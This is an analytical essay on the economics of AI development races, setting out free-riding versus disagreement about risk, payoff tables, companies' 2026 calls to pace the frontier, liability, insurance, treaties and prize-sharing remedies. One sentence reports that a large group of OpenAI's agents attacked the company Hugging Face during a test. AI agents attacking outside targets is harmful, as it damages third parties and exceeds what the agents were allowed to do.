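The models of AI races assume that developers would all prefer less risk than they end up with. That assumption is hard to check because different causes can produce the same behaviour. In the ten-country example, each country supplies one unit of safety effort because it ignores the benefit to the other nine. Suppose instead that the countries cooperate perfectly but believe a catastrophe would cost each of them 1 trillion dollars, when it would cost 10 trillion. They would agree on one unit each and waste the same 405 billion dollars. If 1 trillion were the true figure, one unit each would be the right amount.

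Someone who saw only how much the countries spent on reducing the risk couldn't tell whether they were free-riding, mistaken about the risk, or spending the right amount. A treaty would help only if they were free-riding, and better evidence would help only if they were mistaken.

### Who bears the danger

In *What if we just…didn't build AGI*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Sharpe (2025) set out the coordination view, in which developers might all privately think it mad to race towards AGI without strong safety guarantees, but none wants to hold back while the others press on. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) had already argued from inside OpenAI, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in safety, and that they might have to solve a collective action problem to avoid this.

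Matthew Barnett replied to Sharpe that developers don't face a coordination failure. An AI that destroyed the world would also kill the engineers and investors behind it, so they can't push the harm onto outsiders as a factory does when it pollutes a river. The benefits, such as higher incomes and medical advances, would also spread far beyond the company that developed the AI first. In his view, developers therefore weigh much the same costs and benefits as everyone else, and they choose differently because they disagree about how quickly the risk rises and how much growth is worth. Barnett drew on Jones's model of growth and extinction risk, but that model has a single decision-maker, so it can't show whether rivalry between developers matters.

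Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost–benefit study of American precautions, answered that a developer considers only the risk it adds to the risk its rivals already create. The head of a company may reason that a disaster would kill him whoever caused it, that his competitors are at least as dangerous, and that getting ahead is worth a little more risk. Each company that adds risk in this way then raises the risk that the next company takes for granted.

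In an invented example, two companies would each lose 100 in a disaster, which starts with a 10 per cent chance of happening. Either company can cut a corner that adds 2 percentage points to the risk and takes business worth 3 from the other. The company that does so gains 3 and loses 2 in expected damage, so it goes ahead. If each company cuts five corners, the risk reaches 30 per cent. The business they took from each other cancels out, and each is 20 worse off on average. Both companies were fully exposed to the disaster, but this would have stopped them only if a disaster cost each more than 150 or the business was worth less than 2.

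Barnett's point about shared benefits is harder to answer. Suppose a new system would bring the world benefits of 500 and expected damage of 400. A developer that receives 1 per cent of the benefits and suffers 1 per cent of the damage gains 5 and loses 4, so it makes the same choice as a planner. If it received 10 per cent of the benefits but still suffered 1 per cent of the damage, it would go ahead even if the damage were 4,000. The dispute depends on whether developers receive a larger share of the benefits than of the harm. Shulman has a good reason to think they do. A company a few months behind may lose money on its models while its competitors earn margins of 50 per cent, so catching up can save the company without giving the world much that is new. Some leaders also fear what a rival would do with the power. Shulman notes that Elon Musk helped to found OpenAI largely because he feared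 Google's control of AGI. Barnett considers Musk unusual and thinks most executives want ordinary profits.

Barnett and Shulman disagreed less than it first appeared. Barnett accepted that competition makes companies move faster and take more risk, but he doubted that the best pace for society was much slower. He also pointed to an opposite pressure, because politicians can win credit at home for restrictions whose downsides fall on the whole world. Shulman didn't think most companies or governments would want an indefinite ban even if they could coordinate. He thought leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for testing, but that rivalry prevents them from taking it. He also accepted that many heads of large technology companies don't believe in AGI at all. In his view, this makes coordination harder, because the others have to compete with whatever level of risk the least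 worried developers accept.

Company policies provide some evidence for Shulman's argument about increments. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that developers increasingly measure the risk a model adds to some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI or the company's own previous model. Some companies have begun to use a competitor's model instead, and their safety frameworks let them weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. If every company had such a clause, the least careful could set the standard for all. The clauses show that companies have planned for reasoning about increments, but not that they have acted on it.

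### How beliefs change the game

Like Katzke and Futerman, some writers on AI forums deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that a developer who takes the danger seriously would rather pause than build alone. The next example illustrates their reasoning with two developers and invented numbers. Winning a safe race is worth 100, and each developer loses 900 in a disaster. A developer gets 0 if it loses a safe race or if both pause. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives one developer's expected payoff.

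| Chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster | Both pause | It builds alone | Its rival builds alone | Both build | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 80 | −18 | 31 | No shared wish to pause |
| 8% | 0 | 20 | −72 | −26 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −100 | −180 | −140 | Coordination game |

At 2 per cent, both developers prefer racing to a joint pause, so a race is no coordination failure even in the broad sense. The prisoner's dilemma begins at about 5 per cent and ends at 10. Above that, neither developer wants to build unless the other does. The upper boundary is:

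Chance of disaster = value of winning / (value of winning + loss from a disaster)

If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the boundary would fall to 1 per cent. On this argument, an agreement needs less enforcement than people suppose.

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent in October 2023, according to *What if we just didn’t build AGI*. In the example, that estimate would make him willing to pause if his rivals did. But the example's nine-to-one ratio is made up, and people who expect great things from AI would lose something in a joint pause. Amodei has written that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

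Developers who disagree about the risk can also be playing different games. Suppose one puts the risk at 2 per cent and the other at 20. The optimist builds whatever the pessimist does, and the pessimist builds because the optimist does. The pessimist would call this a tragic race, while the optimist would call it a reasonable gamble. Inspections would achieve nothing, because the optimist doesn't want a joint pause. If new evidence raised the optimist's estimate to 8 per cent, both would gain from an agreement to pause that was backed by penalties. If it raised the estimate to 20 per cent, assurance that the other would pause could be enough without penalties.

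The same table exposes a difficulty in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, in which Ali Dasdan lists five conditions for a coordination failure that resists the usual solutions:

- Several actors decide independently.
- Each actor's pursuit of its own advantage harms the others.
- Pursuing that advantage pays whatever the others do.
- All of them would nevertheless prefer joint restraint.
- Nobody can enforce an agreement.

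Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five conditions, so the only equilibrium is for every developer to race. He argues that even a developer that expects to win would prefer restraint, because nobody knows who will win, a lead may not last, and a hasty winner would probably lose control of its system. He concludes that even winning has a negative expected value. But if so, a developer whose rivals held back would do better to hold back too, and the third condition fails. In the example, the third and fourth conditions both hold only when the risk is between about 5 and 10 per cent.

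Bank runs, one of Dasdan's test cases for the framework, raise the same problem. A depositor does best to leave her money in a sound bank if everyone else does, so a run is a coordination game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. On Dasdan's index of difficulty, AI scores about 4,000 if developers take the catastrophic risk into account, as his argument requires, and about 1,000 if they ignore it.

### Did the companies ask to go slower?

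Barnett proposed using lobbying to test whether companies wanted the whole industry to slow down. If they did, but felt unable to slow down alone, they would lobby for limits on everyone while going as fast as they could. In 2025 he knew of no such lobbying, which suggested to him that the companies didn't want to go much slower.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that the industry may have to coordinate.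 Such common knowledge can be valuable in itself in a coordination game.

In September, Amodei (2026) called for pacing the frontier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Under Amodei's plan, as described in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, companies would admit outside evaluators, those in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

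Amodei published a second essay on 30 November with principles for American legislation, including independent audits and a regulator with the power to stop the release of a dangerous model (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). A few hours later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

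This is close to what Barnett said he would expect to see if companies truly preferred collective restraint. But the employees asked for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and any company that hoped to win would want to slow its rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. The blogger wants Amodei to say whether he would want a pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether rivalry is the obstacle to a pause or he thinks continuing is worth the risk.

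Amodei's earlier position fits Barnett's explanation better. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* reports that in 2023 he was not convinced that slowing down made much sense, because models were then too limited for serious study of deception or loss of control. He already put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, so he must have doubted that a delay would achieve much. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Disagreement may therefore explain why he didn't ask for restraint in 2023, while rivalry may explain why he has trouble getting it now.

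### Slowing down alone

In a prisoner's dilemma, no company would slow down by itself. Yet Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards. It moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and compliance work, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, so it is better evidence of a preference for caution than a halt after an accident would be. However, UA.News reports that smaller research projects continued and will make up for some of the lost time. Six weeks may also be a small sacrifice for better security and a reputation for care.

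In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) report that OpenAI decided not to sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. They point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked.

*An easy coordination problem* (Grace, April 2026) questions whether coordination is as hard as people assume, since four of the people apparently caught up in the race were themselves warning of a huge and imminent danger. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist, argues that workers can justify staying because someone else would take their place. A commenter on the essay objected that this excuse doesn't work for a chief executive, who decides where much of the company's money goes. If four such people feared for their lives, one would expect them to do more than publish essays.

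They could answer that others would carry on without them. Meta, which also builds advanced models, was not among the four companies that backed Amodei in September. Shulman also argued in the forum exchange that a pause by the United States alone could make matters worse, because China would catch up and a closer race would leave less time for safety work when the most dangerous systems arrived. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might slow down too, either because it felt less pressure or because it had been copying American models. Shulman agreed this could happen but expected the gap to close anyway. A developer who shares his view might keep racing while sincerely wanting everyone to stop, so companies' decisions to continue are weak evidence of what they would prefer.

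### The suspicion of self-interest

Companies may also seek regulation to protect themselves from competitors. Suppose new safety rules would cost each of two leading companies 2 billion dollars a year but keep out newcomers that would have taken 5 billion from each. The leaders would lobby for the rules, and so pass Barnett's test, even if they thought AI was perfectly safe.

Events in 2026 partly support this reading. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto observes that two American companies dominated the frontier when Amodei made his proposal, and that some readers took the essay for marketing before Anthropic's share listing. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Anthropic raised 81.3 billion dollars when it listed on 19 November. Delaying its next flagship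 model is unlikely to please new shareholders, but investors may value a company that seems careful.

Sharpe answers the charge by arguing that many independent academics share the concern and that much of the proposed regulation would apply only to large companies. The academics' support suggests that the danger may be real, but it doesn't show what motivates the companies. His second point is more useful, since a law that burdens only large companies does little to protect them from small competitors.

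The details of Amodei's November proposals also count against a purely selfish reading. According to thezvi, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal government in most areas, and he doesn't want companies to be protected from lawsuits because they followed the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection would have good reason to ask for the opposite on both points. His support for chip controls is harder to interpret, because the controls would protect American companies from Chinese competition whatever his reasons.

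A policy can also serve both a company's interests and public safety. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* suggests letting existing AI companies collude to slow the race, though it acknowledges that this would raise their profits and reduce innovation, and might make them dangerously powerful. Evidence that a company would profit from a rule therefore doesn't show that the rule is bad or that the company's concern about risk is insincere.

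### Misjudgement and domestic politics

People can neglect a catastrophic risk even when their interests don't conflict. In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener contrasts the overuse of shared resources with the neglect of rare catastrophes, which people misperceive and mismanage. Villagers can watch a pasture deteriorate and change their rules, but nobody can learn by trial and error from an event that happens once in several centuries, or only once. People also judge a danger partly by how easily they remember an example, and feel less for a million victims than for one whose name they know.

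In the ten-country example, cooperating countries that underestimated the damage by half would still achieve three quarters of the possible surplus. They would have to underestimate it tenfold to lose as much as they do by acting separately. An error that large would be highly unusual for an ordinary danger, but it is quite possible for human extinction, because the estimates are so far apart and the damage depends so much on the value given to future lives.

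Politicians may neglect a danger even when they judge it correctly. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* contrasts them with a homeowner whose roof will fail in ten years. She has a reason to repair it even if she plans to sell the house this year, because buyers will pay more for a sound roof. But a politician who leaves the country safer can't sell that improvement to a successor. The essay applies this argument to the dangers of AI and to the cost of American pensions and health care.

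Misjudgement and weak political incentives explain inaction most convincingly when one country would gain by acting alone, as the United States would by expanding vaccine capacity or adopting Shulman and Thornley's package of precautions.

National governments could remove part of the coordination problem in AI. Shulman notes that the United States and China each have the power to stop their own companies from racing, if they believe the danger is serious. Each would need to be much more convinced to do so while the other country carried on. Alberto reports that President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Trump's remark would make sense in a prisoner's dilemma, but also if he thought the danger was small or that caution would win him no votes. A coordination failure between the two countries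 would require both to want a mutual slowdown, and neither response expressed that wish.

The US government has been more willing to accept oversight than a slower pace. In December, its officials met six companies that had signed the White House accord, including Meta, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. This suggests that the government sees some danger, but each company can meet these commitments without waiting for the others.

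### Telling the explanations apart

People can say that everyone would like less risk without giving anything up, so the most useful evidence comes from choices that require them to sacrifice something. The table lists some observations that would favour one explanation over another.

| Observation | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Developers slow down once inspectors confirm that their rivals have | Coordination failure in the strict sense |
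| Developers support a binding limit but break voluntary ones, even when they know that others are complying | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Developers oppose a limit that would bind every rival, including those abroad | Disagreement about the risk or the benefits |
| Developers change their position after new evidence, while their rivals and the rules stay the same | Disagreement that evidence can reduce |
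| Incumbents support costly rules for newcomers but oppose limits on themselves | Protection from competitors |
| A government declines a precaution that would clearly pay for itself at home | Misjudgement or domestic politics |
| A government acts after a vivid accident that taught experts nothing new | Misjudgement, or politicians' fear of blame |

Several explanations can be true at once, and they can differ between actors. The evidence from 2026 suggests that the leaders of some AI companies now want a slower pace than they are willing to adopt alone. It doesn't show that Meta or either government wants the same, or that any of the companies would accept a long pause if everyone joined it.

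Outside evaluators with access to internal documents could help by comparing what a company tells the public about the danger with what it assumes when it plans its next model. Anthropic's delay may provide evidence sooner. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on safeguards by January. If Anthropic waits longer while its competitors train new models, rivalry constrains it less than the coordination explanation implies. If it resumes because others have moved ahead, despite considering its safeguards inadequate, that would be direct evidence for Shulman's account.

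## Taxes, liability, treaties and payments as remedies

If developers or governments would all prefer less risk but each gains by adding to it, a remedy has to change those gains. Taxes and liability make an actor pay for harm to others. Sharing the prize weakens the motive to race. Treaties and payments are meant for countries that would rather leave the effort to others.

### Charging for risk in advance

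A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, equals the marginal harm that an activity does to other people. In the ten-country example, a unit of safety effort is worth 1 billion dollars to the country that supplies it and 9 billion to the other nine. If an authority charged each country 9 billion for every unit it left out, a missing unit would cost the country 10 billion in all. The country would then add effort until the next unit cost 10 billion, which happens at ten units. The planner would choose the same amount, so the charge would recover the whole deadweight loss of 405 billion dollars. A subsidy of 9 billion per unit would work equally well.

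No authority can tax countries, however. A national government can tax its own companies, but if it counts only the harm to its own citizens, it will set the tax lower than is best for the world. Ten such governments would each aim for one unit of effort and waste the same 405 billion.

The right charge also depends on a disputed probability. If the charge were half the correct amount, each country would supply 5.5 units and the waste would fall to 101 billion. If the authority believed that effort was twice as effective as it is, it would charge 18 billion. Each country would then supply 19 units, and the excessive safety spending would waste 405 billion, as much as with no charge. A charge of a tenth of the correct amount would recover only 19 per cent of the loss. People's estimates of the danger from AI differ by much more than a factor of two.

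Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity can be safer than a tax when harm rises steeply beyond some point. This favours limits near a catastrophic threshold, provided officials know roughly where it is.

### What a firm cannot pay

Liability avoids part of this dispute. A court only has to measure the harm after it happens, and the firm has to estimate the risk for itself. But *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why this fails for harms so large that the injurer can't pay for them. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat an accident that does $100,000 of damage as if it did only $30,000. Such people take too little care and take up activities they should avoid altogether.

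In an invented example, an AI company worth 10 billion dollars has a 2 per cent chance of causing 1 trillion dollars of damage. A precaution that costs 150 million would halve that chance, saving the public 10 billion on average. But the company can pay no more than the 10 billion it is worth, so the precaution would reduce its expected payments only from 200 million to 100 million, and the company skips it.

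This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Taking the precaution would then remove the whole 200 million of expected payments, so the company would take it. Shavell finds that negligence generally gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive to be careful. But a careful company would pay nothing for the remaining 1 per cent risk, so it would have no reason to consider that risk when deciding whether to build the system.

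Negligence can also be hard to prove. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, explains that victims would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the harm, and that under American law not building the system doesn't count as one. He proposes strict liability for some AI harms. In the magazine *Noema*, he compares developing frontier AI to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite.

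Strict liability alone would still not cover a disaster that bankrupts the company, let alone one that leaves no courts. Weil would therefore have companies pay extra damages after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. His aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the simplest version:

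Extra damages = expected harm that nobody could pay for / chance of a near miss

Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. If it also has a 50 per cent chance of causing a near miss, the extra damages charged after a near miss would have to be $20 billion to cover that expected harm. If the chance of a near miss is only 1 per cent, they would have to be $1 trillion, and the company could not pay that any more than it could pay for the catastrophe.

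In a comment on his proposal, Weil accepts that it would not work well if near misses were rare, or if developers expected them to be. He also acknowledges that companies might learn to prevent near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore base the extra damages on how much the measures that prevent the smaller accident would also help prevent the larger one. Estimating that would again involve the disputed probabilities.

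Weil replies, in an article republished by the Institute for Law & AI, that any programme to reduce the risk rests on some estimate of it. This is true, but a jury would have to name a sum, while an inspector can require a backup system without quantifying the risk of extinction. American courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks change is more likely to come through legislation. Legislation would also let companies know the rules before the first accident, which matters if AI develops faster than courts can decide cases. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil was responding to researchers who give liability a smaller role, filling gaps until regulators act.

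### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require companies to insure themselves against the harm they might cause. A company would then have to persuade an insurer that its system was safe enough to cover, which helps if the company's own leaders underrate the danger. Shavell finds that companies take the efficient amount of care when insurers can observe their precautions and set premiums to match. But full insurance can make companies less careful if insurers can't observe those precautions. He gives the example of an electricity company worth 200 million dollars that has to buy 1 billion dollars of cover for a nuclear plant. Without insurance it would risk losing everything it owns, but with full cover it may stop paying for extra inspections that its insurer wouldn't notice.

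Another option is to limit risky activities to firms with enough assets to pay for large losses. In *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2012) propose combining this requirement with strict liability and a tax on the expected harm beyond what the firm could pay. They suggest requiring deepwater oil drillers to show that they could cover about 20 billion dollars, the size of the fund that BP set up after its 2010 spill. American law at the time capped liability for most spills at 75 million dollars.

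To set the tax, the government would invite other oil firms or insurers to bid to cover 5 per cent of the excess losses. If the lowest bid was 10 million dollars, the full tax would be 200 million. The estimate would then come from bidders who lose money if they guess too low. This method would not work for human extinction, because bidders would know that nobody could collect from them.

In the United States, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear reactor accident, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government is responsible for the rest. The paper suggests a similar system for AI, perhaps with a mutual insurer owned by the developers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related proposal in which rival AI firms would share any damages that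 one of them could not pay, with riskier firms paying more.

Sharing liability for damages gives firms a reason to watch one another, but it doesn't add much money. Six companies worth 10 billion dollars each could together pay 6 per cent of a 1 trillion dollar loss, compared with 1 per cent for one company. The formula for dividing the damages might use computing power and revenue, which measure how large a firm is better than how careful it is.

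AI is also difficult to insure. Trout and colleagues report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, so one fault could lead to claims from many customers at once. The length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer billions in cover by 2030 if they work together, but that is far below the cost of the catastrophes discussed here. Trout and many of his co-authors work for insurers or related firms, which stand to profit from such a market.

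Insurers can also withdraw cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they began to exclude terrorism, which grounded airlines and halted construction projects whose lenders required insurance. The American government agreed to share the losses, but Trout and colleagues cite evidence that this subsidy made policyholders less careful.

### Changing the payoffs of a race

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the shared cost of a disaster cancels out of each state's decision, but a liability that falls only on the state that deploys does not. If that liability is P, deployment costs I, and the system is safe with probability π, a state deploys once the value of a safe system exceeds:

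(I + (1 − π) × P) / π

In the earlier example, deployment costs 10, the system is safe 80 per cent of the time, and a disaster costs each state 100. Without liability, a state deploys once the system is worth 12.5. A liability of 100 raises this threshold to 37.5, which was the break-even point for the state that deploys. A liability of 200, the disaster's total cost to the two states, raises it to the planner's threshold of 62.5. If the system is worth 30, deployment leaves the two states 26 worse off in total than if neither had deployed. A liability of 200 would prevent that loss by deterring deployment.

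Tan proposes that the state or company deposit the money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deployment. It would forfeit the deposit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, even if nothing went wrong. In his formula, by contrast, it pays only if the system is unsafe. If forfeiture were certain, a deposit of 40 would deter as much as a liability of 200 with a one-in-five chance of falling due. But a state or company with a certificate would forfeit nothing, so the standard for the certificate would matter more than the size of the deposit.

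Tan uses this design to answer the objection that nobody can enforce liability after extinction. The penalty comes before any disaster, so enforcing it doesn't require a surviving court. He also argues that developers who deploy can't count on escaping payment, because they can't know whether a failure would be survivable. This second argument is weaker, because a developer who thought extinction much more likely than a survivable disaster would give little weight to a payment due afterwards.

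Tan acknowledges that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but argues that smaller deposits would still delay deployment. A state that expected total dominance might be willing to forfeit its deposit. If the racers are states, they would also first have to agree on who holds the money.

Sharing the prize reduces that temptation. Suppose the loser of a safe race receives a share S of the system's value, V. The winner keeps 1 − S, and the disaster still costs both the same. A state's gain from coming first instead of second is then:

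(1 − 2S) × πV − I

Giving the loser one percentage point of the prize narrows the gap by two points, because the point comes out of the winner's share. The table shows the effect of both remedies in the example, using Tan's formulas. The last column gives the value at which the deploying state would break even after paying any expected liability and giving up the loser's share.

| Remedy | A state deploys once the system is worth | It breaks even at |
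|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| Liability of 100 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| Liability of 200 | 62.5 | 87.5 |
| Loser gets 20% | 20.8 | 46.9 |
| Loser gets 40% | 62.5 | 62.5 |

Liability delays deployment until it benefits the two states overall, but the deploying state may still expect to lose after the payment. With a 40 per cent share for the loser, deployment begins exactly where it stops being a loss, which is also the planner's threshold. Smaller shares achieve much less. If the disaster's damage to each state were 1,000 instead of 100, the loser would need almost 49 per cent. At 50 per cent, neither state gains from coming first, and each would prefer the other to bear the cost of deployment. Tan accepts some excessive delay as a margin of safety.

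The best-known version of prize sharing is a windfall clause, under which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. Courts could enforce such a contract against an ordinary company, but a state that had gained power over all its rivals could refuse to pay, and the rivals would know this while still racing. Prize sharing therefore runs into the commitment problem that Fearon identified as a cause of war, and is least dependable when winning matters most. Companies might avoid some of this problem by owning shares in one another before anyone wins, although competition authorities could object.

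### Treaties that countries want to keep

Barrett called a treaty self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In 1994 he showed that such treaties tend either to have few members or to achieve little more than the countries would acting separately.

The ten-country example gives the same result. If some of the countries form a treaty and choose what is best for them as a group, each member supplies as many units of effort as there are members, and each outsider supplies one. With four members, each gains 14 billion dollars, but a member that left would gain 15.5 billion if the other three kept the treaty. The largest stable treaty has three members, and a member would do equally well by leaving. That treaty recovers 48 billion of the 405 billion dollar loss, or 12 per cent. The members could threaten to stop all their efforts if anyone left, but carrying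 out the threat would hurt them too.

Trade restrictions can make membership more attractive. Suppose treaty members stop trading with outsiders, and each broken trading relationship costs both countries 5 billion dollars. If all ten belong, a country that leaves gains 31.5 billion by doing less for safety but loses 45 billion in trade, so it stays. If only one country belongs, no other country wants to join it and lose trade with the other eight. The tipping point is six members, after which each remaining country gains by joining. The restrictions therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Countries can sign safely if the treaty takes effect only when seven have ratified it. If all ten join, they recover the whole 405 billion and lose no trade.

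The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has both features. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of consumption of the controlled chemicals, had ratified it. Members also had to ban trade with non-members in these chemicals and, later, in some products that contained them. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined, and countries have since ended almost all production of the original chemicals. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable trade measures. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew.

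The comparison fits Barrett's theory but doesn't prove it, because protecting the ozone layer was also much cheaper than cutting carbon emissions. A US government study in the 1980s found that the United States would gain far more than it spent even if it acted alone. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point out that a few manufacturers made the chemicals that billions of people used, so governments had few firms to regulate.

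A trade ban also requires a large group that can forgo trade with the outsider. There is no such group in a race between two powers, where each would be banning trade with the other.

### Paying countries to join, or penalising them for staying out

Payments work best when a country would gain too little to act without them, as with the last country to eliminate a disease. The Montreal Protocol's members set up a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' extra costs, and China and India joined over the next two years. Advance purchase commitments for vaccines also use payments to close a gap between private and public gain.

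In the ten-country example, nine members would have to pay the tenth at least 31.5 billion dollars to join. They could afford the payment, because the tenth country's effort, and the extra effort the others then make, would be worth 76.5 billion to the nine. But each of them would also like to be the country that gets paid for holding out. If all ten demanded the 81.5 billion that a lone outsider can get, their demands would total 815 billion, but joint action produces only 500 billion. In 1993 the economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed that payments can enlarge a treaty, but only if some countries are already committed to it.

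William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes penalties instead. It models a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. Without penalties, the only stable groups in the model cut emissions very little. With a small tariff, a large group can be stable and cut emissions deeply. Unlike payments, the tariff doesn't reward a country for holding out. But outsiders may retaliate, and a poor country may have to choose between a costly climate policy and a costly tariff.

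Countries also have to agree on what each should contribute. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think this is easy when the parties are alike and very hard when they aren't. In their example, two chemical companies are polluting a lake that both need. The older, larger one wants a 20 per cent cut in total discharges. The newer one wants its rival to cut by 40 per cent, and wants to make no cuts itself until its cumulative discharges match its rival's. China and the United States have had a similar argument about emissions. Being alike helps countries agree on fair terms but doesn't make them keep to those terms. In the ten-country example, even identical countries want to stay out.

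A rival might also enforce restraint without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states could deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. This would reduce the expected gain from racing. The main objection is that a state would have to judge from outside how close its rival was to dominance, and could act too late to stop it or start a war over a false alarm.

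### The costs of holding back

Remedies can also waste economic benefits. Suppose a new AI system would bring the world $500 billion a year. Delaying it for two years would cost $1 trillion, so the delay would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability of a $100 trillion catastrophe by more than 1 percentage point. Gans (2024) stresses that there is already evidence of substantial benefits from AI, while it is uncertain whether the feared harms will occur or whether regulating AI alone would prevent them.

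Uncertainty can also be a reason to adopt a technology slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that spreads through many sectors while society is still learning whether it will cause a disaster. Some uses may be impossible to reverse. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as years pass without a disaster.

A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the learning. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous and, if it is, the danger has a 20 per cent chance of coming to light each year. After five years without a sign of danger, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 25 per cent, and after ten years to 10 per cent. A use that brings a gain of 10 but would cause damage of 30 if the technology is dangerous becomes worth the risk after four years, or after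 ten years if the damage would be 100.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the damage it could do is large and grows with its productivity. This is because uses that can't be reversed would expose society to the greater damage that later versions could do. However, years without a disaster are reassuring only if the danger would have appeared by then, so they provide little evidence about a risk that appears only in more capable systems.

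Firms that ignore part of the damage adopt such a technology inefficiently, and the same rule for every sector generally isn't enough to correct this. Suppose two uses of AI are each worth 10 to the firms using them, but one does 2 of expected harm to other people and the other does 30. Only the second does more harm than it is worth, but a uniform tax stops both uses if it is above 10 and neither if it is below. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that Acemoglu and Lensman favour combining a tax on machine learning with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

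Financial requirements can protect established companies from competition. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is only about $100,000. Requiring owners to have $2 million in assets would exclude some potential owners who would willingly pay the $100,000. For the same reason, Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that their requirement might shut out the most efficient oil drillers. But a requirement set too low would attract small firms with little to lose. In an AI race, excluding some firms could also lower the risk.

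A rule can also fail to cover the risk it was meant to reduce. Lawfare gives the example of mandatory safety audits for models above a fixed size, which would not cover smaller models once new designs made them equally dangerous. Companies would still pay for the audits and would have a reason to choose the unaudited designs.
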